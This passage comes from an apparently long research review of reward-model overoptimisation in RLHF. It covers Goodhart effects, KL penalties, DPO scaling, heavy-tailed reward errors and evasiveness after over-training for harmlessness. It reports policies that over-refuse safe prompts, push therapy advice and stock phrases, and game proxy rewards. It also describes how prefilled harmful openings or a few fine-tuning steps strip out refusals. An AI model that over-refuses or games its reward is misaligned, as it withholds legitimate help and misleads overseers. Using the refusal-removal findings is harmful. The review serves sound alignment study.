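where σ_J is the standard deviation of the human ratings and ρ is their correlation with proxy reward. A correlation of 0.5 therefore gives half the initial gain that a perfect proxy would give. Choi and colleagues add a second term proportional to d², which is negative if, for example, human ratings level off among the responses with the highest proxy rewards. With a negative second term, the forecast has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve.

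Tests of the forecast used existing summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. In most tests, one person's ratings served as the proxy and the other people's ratings as the measure of quality. The two coefficients were estimated on 30% of the items and used to predict the gain on the remaining 70% as weight shifted towards items with high proxy scores. Including the second term made the predictions more accurate.

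But they checked KL distances only up to 0.10 nats, and even best-of-2 reaches about 0.19. They present the negative term as a sign that gains are slowing and say explicitly that it does not predict a fall in ratings. In a small training experiment scored by a reward model, the gain was about half that of ideal reweighting at the same KL distance.

Aouad and colleagues used a much larger judge in their 2026 experiments, but they fitted only the highest gold reward reached with each proxy. A curve has a highest point whether or not it falls afterwards, so a good fit to those points doesn't confirm that gold reward falls after the peak. The clearest evidence of a fall with human judges still comes from the 2020 and 2023 experiments, which used policies of no more than 7 billion parameters.

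### Training without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms train the policy on preference comparisons without first fitting a reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, its loss is

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}$$

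This is the Bradley-Terry loss with β log(π/π₀) in place of a reward model's score, so the policy defines an "implicit reward". The coefficient β, unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' curves, acts like the strength of a KL penalty, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the initial policy.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained openly available Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, using seven values of β. In place of gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to the dataset's own.

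Win rates rose and then fell with KL distance under all three methods. With loose KL budgets, many policies performed best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest. Under IPO, the largest model's win rate fell little or not at all, but the model also stayed closer to the initial policy, so it may not have moved far enough to reach a peak.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL distance. A quadratic in d, the square root of KL distance, fitted about as well as the formula. The results therefore support a peak when win rate is plotted against d, but they don't support the formula's use of a logarithm.

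A policy can go wrong without a separate reward model because the comparisons leave much of its behaviour undetermined. Suppose the initial policy gives responses A, B and C equal probability, and the data contain one comparison favouring A over B and another favouring B over A. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B remain equally probable, even if nearly all the probability goes to C, which appears in neither comparison. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the training data.

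Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether policies were simply exploiting a preference for long summaries by adding a length correction to the training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Win rates still peaked and fell, so length can't be the only feature these policies exploit. The correction may even have made the fall worse, and at small KL distances the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one.

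Training statistics were of little use for predicting the decline. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to the win rate.

People supplied the training comparisons, so GPT-4 was judging policies that had not learned from its own labels. That may be why its judgments showed a fall here but not in the AlpacaFarm experiment, though the tasks and training methods also differed. These win rates can't establish that people would place the peak at the same KL distance.

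*RePO* (2025), which introduces another direct alignment method, reports that the same formula accurately fits GPT-4 win rates. The researchers plotted win rates against the average difference in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses, rather than KL distance, to avoid the computation that KL distance requires. Their fit therefore can't show the KL distance at which quality peaks.

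## Why does gold reward fall, and what can a KL penalty prevent?

Gold reward falls when the proxy overrates some bad responses and optimisation makes those responses common. Gao and colleagues discussed the possible errors using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects. Some effects only make gold reward rise less than the proxy predicts, while others can make it fall.

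### Selection on noise

Suppose a response's proxy reward is its gold reward plus random noise unrelated to quality. Choosing the highest proxy reward then favours good responses, but it also favours lucky ones. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart. If gold reward and noise both follow bell curves with an average of 0, and their variances are σ² and τ², the expected gold reward of a response with proxy reward c is

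$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold} \mid \text{proxy} = c] = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,c$$

The fraction of a gain in proxy reward that carries over to gold reward is the covariance of the two rewards, σ², divided by the variance of proxy reward, σ² + τ². If σ² and τ² are both 1, half of any gain in proxy reward is luck. Best-of-1,000 would then reach an average proxy reward of 4.58 and an average gold reward of 2.29, whereas a perfect proxy would give a gold reward of 3.24.

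The fraction is always positive, so under these assumptions gold reward can only rise as proxy reward rises. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, and concluded that either the noise had a different distribution or there was another kind of error. Noise with occasional enormous values can make gold reward rise and then fall back towards its starting value. But if the noise is independent of quality, best-of-n can't push average gold reward below that starting value, because a better response is always at least as likely as a worse one to get a high proxy reward.

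In the fitted curves, Gao and colleagues interpret noise as lowering the coefficient α. The downward bend, β, needs another explanation.

### Responses unlike the training data

Gao and colleagues expected most of the bend to come from extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data, even though the extra length no longer improves them. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies do this in other experiments. If larger reward models generalise better, this explanation also fits the finding that β shrank as the proxy grew, but they didn't test the explanation separately.

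A reward model can score a bad response highest when it has too few comparisons to learn from. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, imagine three possible responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons between the first and second responses, but only one between the first and third. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first response has a 27% chance of losing that one comparison. If it loses, the training loss keeps falling as the third response's score rises, so the best-fitting score is infinitely high. Unrestricted optimisation then leads to a policy that always gives the third response, whose true reward is 0.

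If the first response wins instead, the third gets an infinitely low score. This score is just as wrong, but it does no damage because the policy avoids the third response. Optimisation leads the policy to produce responses that the proxy overrates and to avoid most of those it underrates.

Real reward models don't reach these extremes, because they generalise between similar responses and usually make only one pass through the data. This accident also can't explain the results of Gao and colleagues, whose labels always favoured the response with the higher gold reward. Their proxies more likely generalised badly from correct labels.

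Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) provide more direct evidence in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained GPT-2 models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, and compared a reward model trained only on the initial policy's summaries with one repeatedly retrained on the current policy's summaries. Each used 60,000 labels. Labellers preferred summaries from the policy trained with the retrained reward model in 64% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles. Retraining made little difference on two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a given style. The researchers warned that results varied considerably between training runs.

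### Features that accompany quality

A reward model may also learn to reward a feature that accompanies quality without causing it, which is called causal Goodhart. Informative answers tend to be long, so length predicts quality in the data, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. Gao and colleagues expected this to look the same as noise in their plots, with gold reward rising less but not falling. Gold reward would fall only if too much of the feature did harm, as when padding makes the answer hard to find.

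Labellers can make a similar mistake. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, the policies trained purely by reinforcement learning copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Copying keeps a summary accurate, and the researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries accurate. But labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons on Reddit and 84% on news. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers had used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

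The last kind in the classification is adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, but warned that their fitted curves might not hold for more capable models.

### Rare errors and common errors

The effect of an error also depends on how often the initial policy gives the overrated response. Wahi (2026) illustrates this in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* with five possible outputs and two proxies.

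| Output | Initial probability | Gold reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A greatly overrates the two rarest outputs, d and e. Proxy B scores every output almost correctly except a, which is both the worst and the most common. Best-of-n on these values gives the following results, with KL distances calculated from the actual probabilities.

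| n | KL distance, proxy A | Gold reward, proxy A | KL distance, proxy B | Gold reward, proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 3.35 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.25 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

With proxy A, gold reward rises and then falls. With few samples, d and e seldom appear, so best-of-n mostly replaces a with b and c. With many samples, e almost always appears and is selected. A KL budget of about 1 nat would stop optimisation near the peak.

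No KL budget would help with proxy B, because gold reward falls from the first step. The policy needs only log 2, or 0.69 nats, to give the worst output every time. Wahi found the same contrast with exponential reweighting, the method Aouad and colleagues used alongside best-of-n. The example is purely numerical, so it can't show which kind of error is more common in real reward models. Errors on common responses should be easier to find before training, because an ordinary sample from the initial policy would contain many of them.

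### The KL penalty as early stopping

In the version used by Ziegler and colleagues, a KL penalty changes the reward for response y to prompt x to

$$r(x,y) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm is the KL distance. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep responses varied and to keep the policy where the reward model was still valid. In their story tasks, it also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because they asked labellers to judge only style.

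They found that runs with the same λ but different random seeds could end at quite different KL distances. In some experiments, they therefore set a target distance and adjusted λ during training, raising it by up to 2% per update when the policy was beyond the target and lowering it by up to 2% when it was short of the target.

Gao and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty improves gold reward at a given KL distance. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with several penalty strengths, and all the runs followed the same curve of gold reward against KL distance. A stronger penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on the curve, much as early stopping would. At the same KL distance, the penalised policies had higher proxy rewards but no higher gold rewards. Gao and colleagues cautioned that the result might be particularly sensitive to training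 settings.

If the penalty does work this way, it can prevent overoptimisation only if someone chooses the right strength. Suppose proxy reward rises by s for each unit of d. The penalised reward is then sd − λd², which is highest at

$$d = \frac{s}{2\lambda}$$

Halving λ doubles d and quadruples the KL distance. The stopping point depends on the slope of proxy reward, not on where gold reward peaks, so finding the right λ still requires an independent measure of quality.

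Later work confirms that a KL penalty can help in practice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that unrestricted training usually improved only modestly on the initial policy, while a KL penalty worked "decently well". Gradient regularisation did better still when the reward model was weak. Each method was run at its best strength, so the KL penalty could have beaten an unrestricted run that went past its peak merely by stopping the policy near that point.

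### KL budgets for different models

A KL budget that works for one model may fail for another. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. In most runs they replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses. The smallest and largest models moved steadily further from their initial policies in KL distance without immediately collapsing. At similar distances, the 2.8-billion-parameter model had severely overoptimised, and it did not beat its initial policy in any of these runs.

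It would be odd for the middle size to be the most fragile, and Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting only once, so chance may explain part of the pattern. In contrast, Gao and colleagues found that two policy sizes peaked at almost the same KL distance, but they used the same reward model for both.

The collapses happened without a KL penalty. Runs with a well-tuned penalty stayed stable, even at a learning rate ten times higher than one that made the middle model collapse. Çağatan and Akgün explain that a KL penalty grows as the policy drifts and pulls it back, whereas an entropy bonus grows as the policy's own responses become less probable, which encourages further drift. The penalty limited the KL distance, but these experiments don't establish a rule for choosing that limit for a new model.

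### Heavy-tailed errors

If the proxy's errors all lie in a range of width M, a KL limit restricts how much they can grow on average. Wahi shows that the average gap between proxy and gold reward can then widen by at most M√(K/2) at a KL distance of K. For M = 1 and K = 0.02 nats, that is 0.1. But reward models often have no fixed maximum score, so the guarantee may not apply.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write proxy reward as gold reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a value t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. They proved that if the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL distance.

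The proof raises the probability of extreme responses by just enough. Suppose the initial policy's proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. The new policy produces responses with proxy reward above t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves like the initial policy.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Rise in average proxy reward | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
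| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 15 | 0.020 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 |

As the scores of the extreme responses grow, the responses become rarer, so the rise in proxy reward stays the same. The KL distance shrinks because the policy changes fewer and fewer responses. If the extreme scores are pure error and gold reward has light tails, average gold reward stays close to its starting value. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this failure to improve gold reward despite an enormous proxy reward, although gold reward need not fall.

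This trick fails with a light tail. If the initial probability of exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ, raising it to 10/t would require a KL divergence of close to 10 nats, however large t became.

If the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of gold reward, weakening the KL penalty never lowers average gold reward. The optimal policy under a penalty of weight λ multiplies each response's initial probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the reward model's score. Since r is gold reward plus error, e^(r/λ) equals e^(gold/λ) × e^(error/λ), and the error factor doesn't affect average gold reward because it is independent. With heavy-tailed errors, the average of e^(error/λ) is infinite, so no optimal policy exists.

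Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The rewards for the Llama model's text looked light-tailed, though the larger model's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the Llama model and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

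The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues still concluded that the fall in gold reward seen by Gao and colleagues probably came from errors that depend on quality, as happens when the responses a proxy overrates most are also bad. They acknowledged that OpenAI's reward models might instead have had heavier tails than the open ones.

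Optimisation may also create heavy tails in the reward distribution that ordinary samples don't reveal. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) tested policies trained to exploit a reward model with unusual token sequences. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed heavier tails, and gold reward rose sharply and then collapsed. Gold reward was steadier under Rényi divergence, a different measure of distance. Because the policies were deliberately trained to attack the reward model, the test doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such tails.

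### Refusals can disappear at a small average KL distance

KL distance is an average over prompts, so a policy can change drastically on a few prompts while the average stays small. Suppose the initial policy refuses harmful prompts 99% of the time and gives a harmful answer the other 1%, and optimisation lowers the refusal rate to 50%. For a single prompt, KL distance splits exactly into a part between the two groups of responses and a part within them:

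$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_{g} \pi(g)\log\frac{\pi(g)}{\pi_0(g)} + \sum_g \pi(g)\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid g) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid g)\big)$$

Here g is either "refusal" or "harmful answer". The second sum is never negative, and it is zero if every response in a group becomes more or less probable by the same factor. The first sum is therefore the least KL distance at which the change is possible:

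$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.01} = -0.34 + 1.96 = 1.61 \text{ nats}$$

If harmful prompts make up 5% of all prompts and the policy doesn't change on the rest, the average KL distance is 0.05 × 1.61, or about 0.08 nats. The same calculation gives the KL distance for other changes.

| Refusal rate after optimisation | Least KL distance on harmful prompts | Average over all prompts |
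|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.82 | 0.19 |
| 0% | 4.61 | 0.23 |

In the first row, making harmful answers ten times as common adds an average of 0.007 nats. Even the complete loss of refusals adds little more than the 0.19 nats of best-of-2. In a training run that reaches 10 nats, such a change would not be noticeable in the overall KL distance. Over-refusal can increase with equally little KL. If the initial policy refuses 1% of the time on safe prompts that look dangerous, raising that to 50% also adds at least 1.61 nats on those prompts.

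A KL penalty applies to each response, so averaging doesn't weaken it on harmful prompts. It may still be too small to matter. Suppose harmful answers all score Δ points more than refusals. The ideal policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by e^(Δ/λ), and moving from odds of 1 to 99 to even odds takes a factor of 99. The reward advantage needed is therefore

$$\Delta = \lambda \log 99 \approx 4.6\lambda$$

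Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001. At that value, an advantage of 0.0046 points for the harmful answer would be enough. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to people preferring the harmful answer 50.1% of the time. The penalty would offer almost no protection against a reward model that slightly favoured compliance with harmful requests.

### Safety training in the first few tokens

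Refusals may be especially easy to lose because they often depend on how a response begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their pretrained versions on 330 harmful instructions, using GPT-4 to judge whether the responses were harmful. The safety-trained Llama model began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

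The opening words of a response had a large effect on whether it was harmful. The pretrained Llama model, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses 68.6% of the time. When Qi and colleagues made its responses start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. They also measured the KL distance between the safety-trained and pretrained models at each token of harmful answers. The distance was much larger over the first few tokens than later, so safety training had mostly changed how responses begin.

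Qi and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning encourages this pattern. A policy that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening during training, so it gets little feedback on how to recover from one. When they supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful responses rose with the number of tokens, from near zero to over 50%. Further training on 100 harmful examples raised the Llama model's rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, with the largest changes again in the first few tokens.

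That training was designed to make the model harmful, unlike ordinary reward optimisation, but it shows how few updates can undo this kind of safety training. A policy that could still refuse after a compliant opening would be harder to change. If the initial policy in the earlier calculation did so nine times out of ten, only 0.1% of its responses would be harmful, and raising that to 50% would require a KL distance of at least 2.8 nats instead of 1.61.

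Presenting safety training data in stages can help the training affect later tokens in a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that this method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between positions 20 and 100, averaged over three models.

A policy can become much worse even if it stays close enough to the initial policy to write normal text. In 2019 experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the kind of text that labellers had rated worst. The resulting policy, trained with a KL penalty, wrote fluent, offensive text.

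## What happens when a policy is trained too long on a reward for harmlessness?

A policy trained too long on a reward for harmlessness usually becomes evasive. It produces little harmful content and its harmlessness score stays high, but it refuses safe requests or answers them with stock phrases. Anthropic researchers observed this in 2022, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that newer models can fail the same way.

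### Therapy advice at any sign of displeasure

Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many policies gave the same exaggerated responses to every question that was even slightly sensitive. These policies recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. This greatly limited their usefulness.

Bai and colleagues separated the reward model's scores by type of prompt. At intervals during training, they had a 52-billion-parameter policy respond to new helpfulness prompts and to new prompts meant to provoke harmful responses, and compared its scores with those of the responses in the human comparison data. The policy scored within the ordinary range of the data on helpfulness prompts, but in the upper tail on the provocative ones. They concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and probably under-optimised helpfulness, and they expected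 such a policy to be very hard to provoke but not very helpful.

Those scores came from the reward model used to train the policy, so they can't show a fall in gold reward. A score in the upper tail is also weak evidence of a problem, because a plain refusal would probably outscore most responses in a dataset collected by provoking bad behaviour. The therapy advice is better evidence that training had gone wrong.

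Bai and colleagues' explanation is that refusing is easy to learn. A policy only needs to recognise a harmful request and reply with something like "I can't answer that". They would have preferred a policy that explained why the request was harmful and perhaps talked the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". But the workers had always picked the more harmful response, so the policy never learned to give such replies beyond the first turn of a conversation.

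They partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and they planned to have workers choose the best response in future.

### Why refusals spread to safe prompts

A simple calculation shows how a reward that gives too little weight to helpfulness can make refusals spread. Suppose a policy can't tell certain prompts apart, and a fraction q of them are harmful. Refusing instead of answering gains a points of reward on a harmful prompt and loses b points on a safe one. The average gain from refusing all of them is qa − (1 − q)b, which is positive when

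$$q > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

If a and b are equal, refusing gives a higher average reward than answering only when more than half of the prompts are harmful. If b is a twentieth of a, the threshold falls to about 5%, and the share of harmful prompts among questions from unhappy users might well exceed that. If b is zero, refusing never lowers the reward.

The gain from refusing is largest on plainly harmful prompts, so training should affect those first and borderline prompts later. That would explain why over-refusal appears in policies that have trained for a long time. Adding helpfulness prompts can counteract over-refusal if some of them look sensitive, because those prompts lower q. Penalising refusals counteracts it by raising b.

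### Harsh replies and stock phrases

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to remove the incentive to be evasive. Anthropic's earlier assistant had often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The researchers traced this to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful prompts. In the new method, a language model chose the less harmful of two responses according to a written principle, while people still compared responses for helpfulness.

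The resulting policies were almost never evasive, but too much training led to other faults. Some policies responded too harshly to harmful prompts, and some added the same comforting phrases to most of their replies. When asked in a test whether white people are superior to other races, one policy clearly rejected the idea, then added "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offered to listen. Such phrases probably raised the reward on many sensitive prompts, whether or not they suited the question.

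Bai, Kadavath and colleagues tried several remedies. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or over-reactive responses. They also drew one of 16 principles at random for each comparison, which made the reward model's scores more robust than using a single principle throughout.

The third remedy was to make the labels less extreme. The labelling model gave a probability that each response was the better one, and training the reward model on these probabilities worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. When the labelling model wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1 anyway. The researchers therefore limited them to 20–80%, which helped slightly, and then to 40–60%, which helped more. Without a limit, the policies learned to give more extreme responses.

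The Bradley-Terry formula may explain this. If the label gives the better response a probability p of being preferred, the loss for that comparison is lowest when the better response's score exceeds the other's by log(p/(1 − p)).

| Probability in the label | Best-fitting score difference |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 100% | Unlimited |

With a 60% limit, a comforting phrase that won every comparison would add only about 0.4 points to a response. The limit also reduces what a policy gains by refusing, the quantity a in the earlier calculation, so refusing is the higher-reward choice on fewer borderline prompts. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues reported the benefits of all these remedies as qualitative impressions and did not measure each one's effect on over-training.

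Rewarding a stock phrase can also ruin a training run. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept apologising, which raised its reward, until training collapsed. The reward model may have learned this from examples of refusals, which often begin with an apology, but Huang and colleagues don't say that safety data were the cause. They give the case as a single illustration and don't report how often the policy apologised or when the collapse began.

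### A policy that seemed best at step 250

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) replaced the long list of principles with roughly one, "do what's best for humanity". They took a 175-billion-parameter model that already had some helpfulness training and trained it further against two reward models. One had learned from the new AI labels and human helpfulness comparisons, and the other from the AI labels alone.

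The policy trained without helpfulness data seemed best around step 250. Later in training, it often began responses with "I am not designed to" or "I am not qualified to". The table summarises how it responded at different steps when asked to choose between immortality and limitless power.

| Step | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Chooses immortality, which would leave time to gain knowledge and perhaps power |
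| 100 | Chooses immortality, warns that limitless power could be dangerous and says there is no right answer |
| 250 | Declines to choose and leaves such questions to humans |
| 400 | Declines and suggests consulting family, friends, doctors, lawyers and counsellors |
| 500 | Declines and offers counselling or mental health resources |

The policy already refused to answer this harmless question at step 250. The improvement and later decline are easier to see on a second question, about being invisible in a high school for a day. The initial policy suggested spying on people and stealing food. At step 250, the policy said that invisibility could be interesting but could also lead to invasions of privacy and harmful pranks. By step 400, it would not discuss the question.

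Kundu and colleagues suspect that the policy became over-trained mainly because its reward model had no helpfulness data. In the earlier calculation, that corresponds to b being close to zero. The policy trained with helpfulness data generally gave more nuanced responses, even at step 500. The researchers chose step 250 by reading sample conversations, so it is not a measured peak. They also noted that the over-trained policy was harder to provoke into harmful responses.

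The offer of mental health support resembles the therapy advice in Bai and colleagues' experiments, but here a language model provided the harmlessness labels. Crowdworkers' preferences therefore can't be the only cause of such responses.

### Over-refusal in newer models

The clearest measurements come from *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which introduces a model that classifies responses as safe, unsafe or controversial. The researchers used it to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on harmful prompts only. A response received a reward of 1 if the classifier labelled it safe and 0 otherwise.

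They compared this safety-only reward with a hybrid reward. In the hybrid, a separate model scored each response's helpfulness, but scores were capped at −5 for refusals and −10 for unsafe responses. Other models judged the responses to 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 safe ones. These are the percentages for the version that answers without reasoning first.

| Policy | Safe, according to WildGuard | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Refusals | Win rate on Arena-Hard |
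|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.7 | 47.5 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
| Safety-only reward | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 | 8.5 |
| Hybrid reward | 98.1 | 86.5 | 5.3 | 10.7 |

The refusal rate includes justified refusals of harmful prompts, and the researchers give no separate rate for safe ones. If the rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the safety-only policy refused about 2,135 of them. Only 2,000 of the prompts were harmful, so it would have refused at least about 135 of the 210 safe ones, or 64%.

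The win rate on Arena-Hard, a broad test of response quality, fell by only one percentage point, and scores in mathematics and science rose slightly. A developer who relied on such general tests could fail to notice that a policy refuses nearly every sensitive request.

The researchers plotted safety and refusal rates against training steps. The formula for the KL distance between groups of responses gives a lower limit on how far the policy moved. Raising the refusal rate from 12.9% to 96.6% requires an average KL distance of at least

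$$0.966\log\frac{0.966}{0.129} + 0.034\log\frac{0.034}{0.871} = 1.8 \text{ nats}$$

on the test prompts. The real distance may have been much greater, but near-total refusal is possible well within the 10 nats that OpenAI considered typical for reinforcement learning on summarisation. A KL penalty with λ = 0.001 would lower the reward by only about 0.002 points at 1.8 nats.

The hybrid reward makes refusing worthwhile much less often than the safety-only reward, under which refusing is better whenever answering carries any risk. If a safe, useful answer would score 0 under the hybrid reward, refusing (−5) beats answering only when the answer has more than a 50% chance of being unsafe (−10).

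Whether fewer refusals made the hybrid policy less safe is harder to judge. WildGuard and Qwen3-235B both rated almost all of the safety-only policy's responses as safe, but the shares they rated safe for the hybrid policy differed by nearly 12 percentage points. WildGuard may have missed some harmful responses, or Qwen3-235B may have rated some safe ones as unsafe.

Training on safe prompts that look dangerous is another way to discourage over-refusal. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), safety training for Mistral and Qwen models included such prompts from a test called OR-Bench, with a separate reward for answering them helpfully. The safety reward levelled off while the helpfulness reward rose slightly. Since refusing an OR-Bench prompt earned almost nothing, the researchers concluded that the models had avoided over-refusal. This evidence comes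 from the training reward, so it wouldn't reveal any refusals that the reward model scored too highly.

Kim and Kumar (2026) found in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that a separate helpfulness reward doesn't always prevent a decline. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers. They rewarded helpful answers on harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, they rewarded both a safe final answer and harmful content in the reasoning, to encourage the model to explore dangerous interpretations before deciding how to respond.

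In their first version, the safety of the final answers levelled off early, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. The harmlessness reward alone can't explain this decline, because the reward for harmful reasoning was still changing the policy after answer safety had levelled off. Once harmlessness stops improving, further training mainly optimises the other parts of the reward.

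Kim and Kumar attribute the loss of helpfulness to a KL budget shared by harmful and harmless prompts. But they used a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.001, not a fixed limit, and such a penalty applies to each response separately. More likely, training on harmful prompts changed weights that the model also uses to respond to harmless prompts.

### Training steps and KL distance

None of these experiments shows the KL distance at which evasiveness begins. Bai and colleagues plotted reward against d for other runs, but plotted the separate helpfulness and harmlessness scores against training progress. *Constitutional AI* measures training progress by the number of training sequences, and Kundu and colleagues measure it by the number of reinforcement learning steps. Huang and colleagues measured KL distance in their main experiments but not in the apology case. They also averaged it per token,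 so an average of 0.05 nats would be 10 nats over a 200-token response.

Training steps don't convert reliably into KL distance, because the rate depends on the learning rate, the reward and any penalty. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If the same was true of Kundu and colleagues' policy, its KL distance from its starting point was about four times as large at step 500 as at step 250.

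### Is this a fall in harmlessness?

*Constitutional AI* offers the most direct evidence, because the researchers measured harmlessness in two ways on the same policies. One policy was trained on human comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Late in its training, its harmlessness Elo score fell, meaning crowdworkers chose its responses less often. But the policy became steadily less harmful according to ratings from a model trained to score the harmfulness of conversations from 0 to 4. The second test used 64 hand-picked provocative prompts, with 256 responses to each.

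The instructions to the crowdworkers probably explain the difference. If two responses were similarly harmless, the workers had to prefer the more thoughtful and transparent one to the more evasive one. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues suspect that the policy lost comparisons because it had become more evasive. The Elo score of a policy trained only for helpfulness also fell, but probably because that policy had become more willing to help with dangerous requests.

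The reward model may have accurately represented the choices of the workers whose earlier comparisons it learned from, in which case the policy did not exploit an error in it. Anthropic had not told those workers to mark down evasive responses, and the later workers applied a different standard. More comparisons under the old instructions would not have made the policy less evasive. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the same gold model supplied the labels and judged the policies, so a change of standard couldn't have caused the fall.

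If harmlessness means only avoiding harmful output, these experiments give little sign that it fell. Harmful output stayed low or kept decreasing wherever researchers measured it during training for harmlessness. The evidence is limited because the ratings from 0 to 4 may be poorly calibrated and Kundu and colleagues offer only sample conversations. The harsh replies are also borderline harmful, because an unfair accusation can offend.

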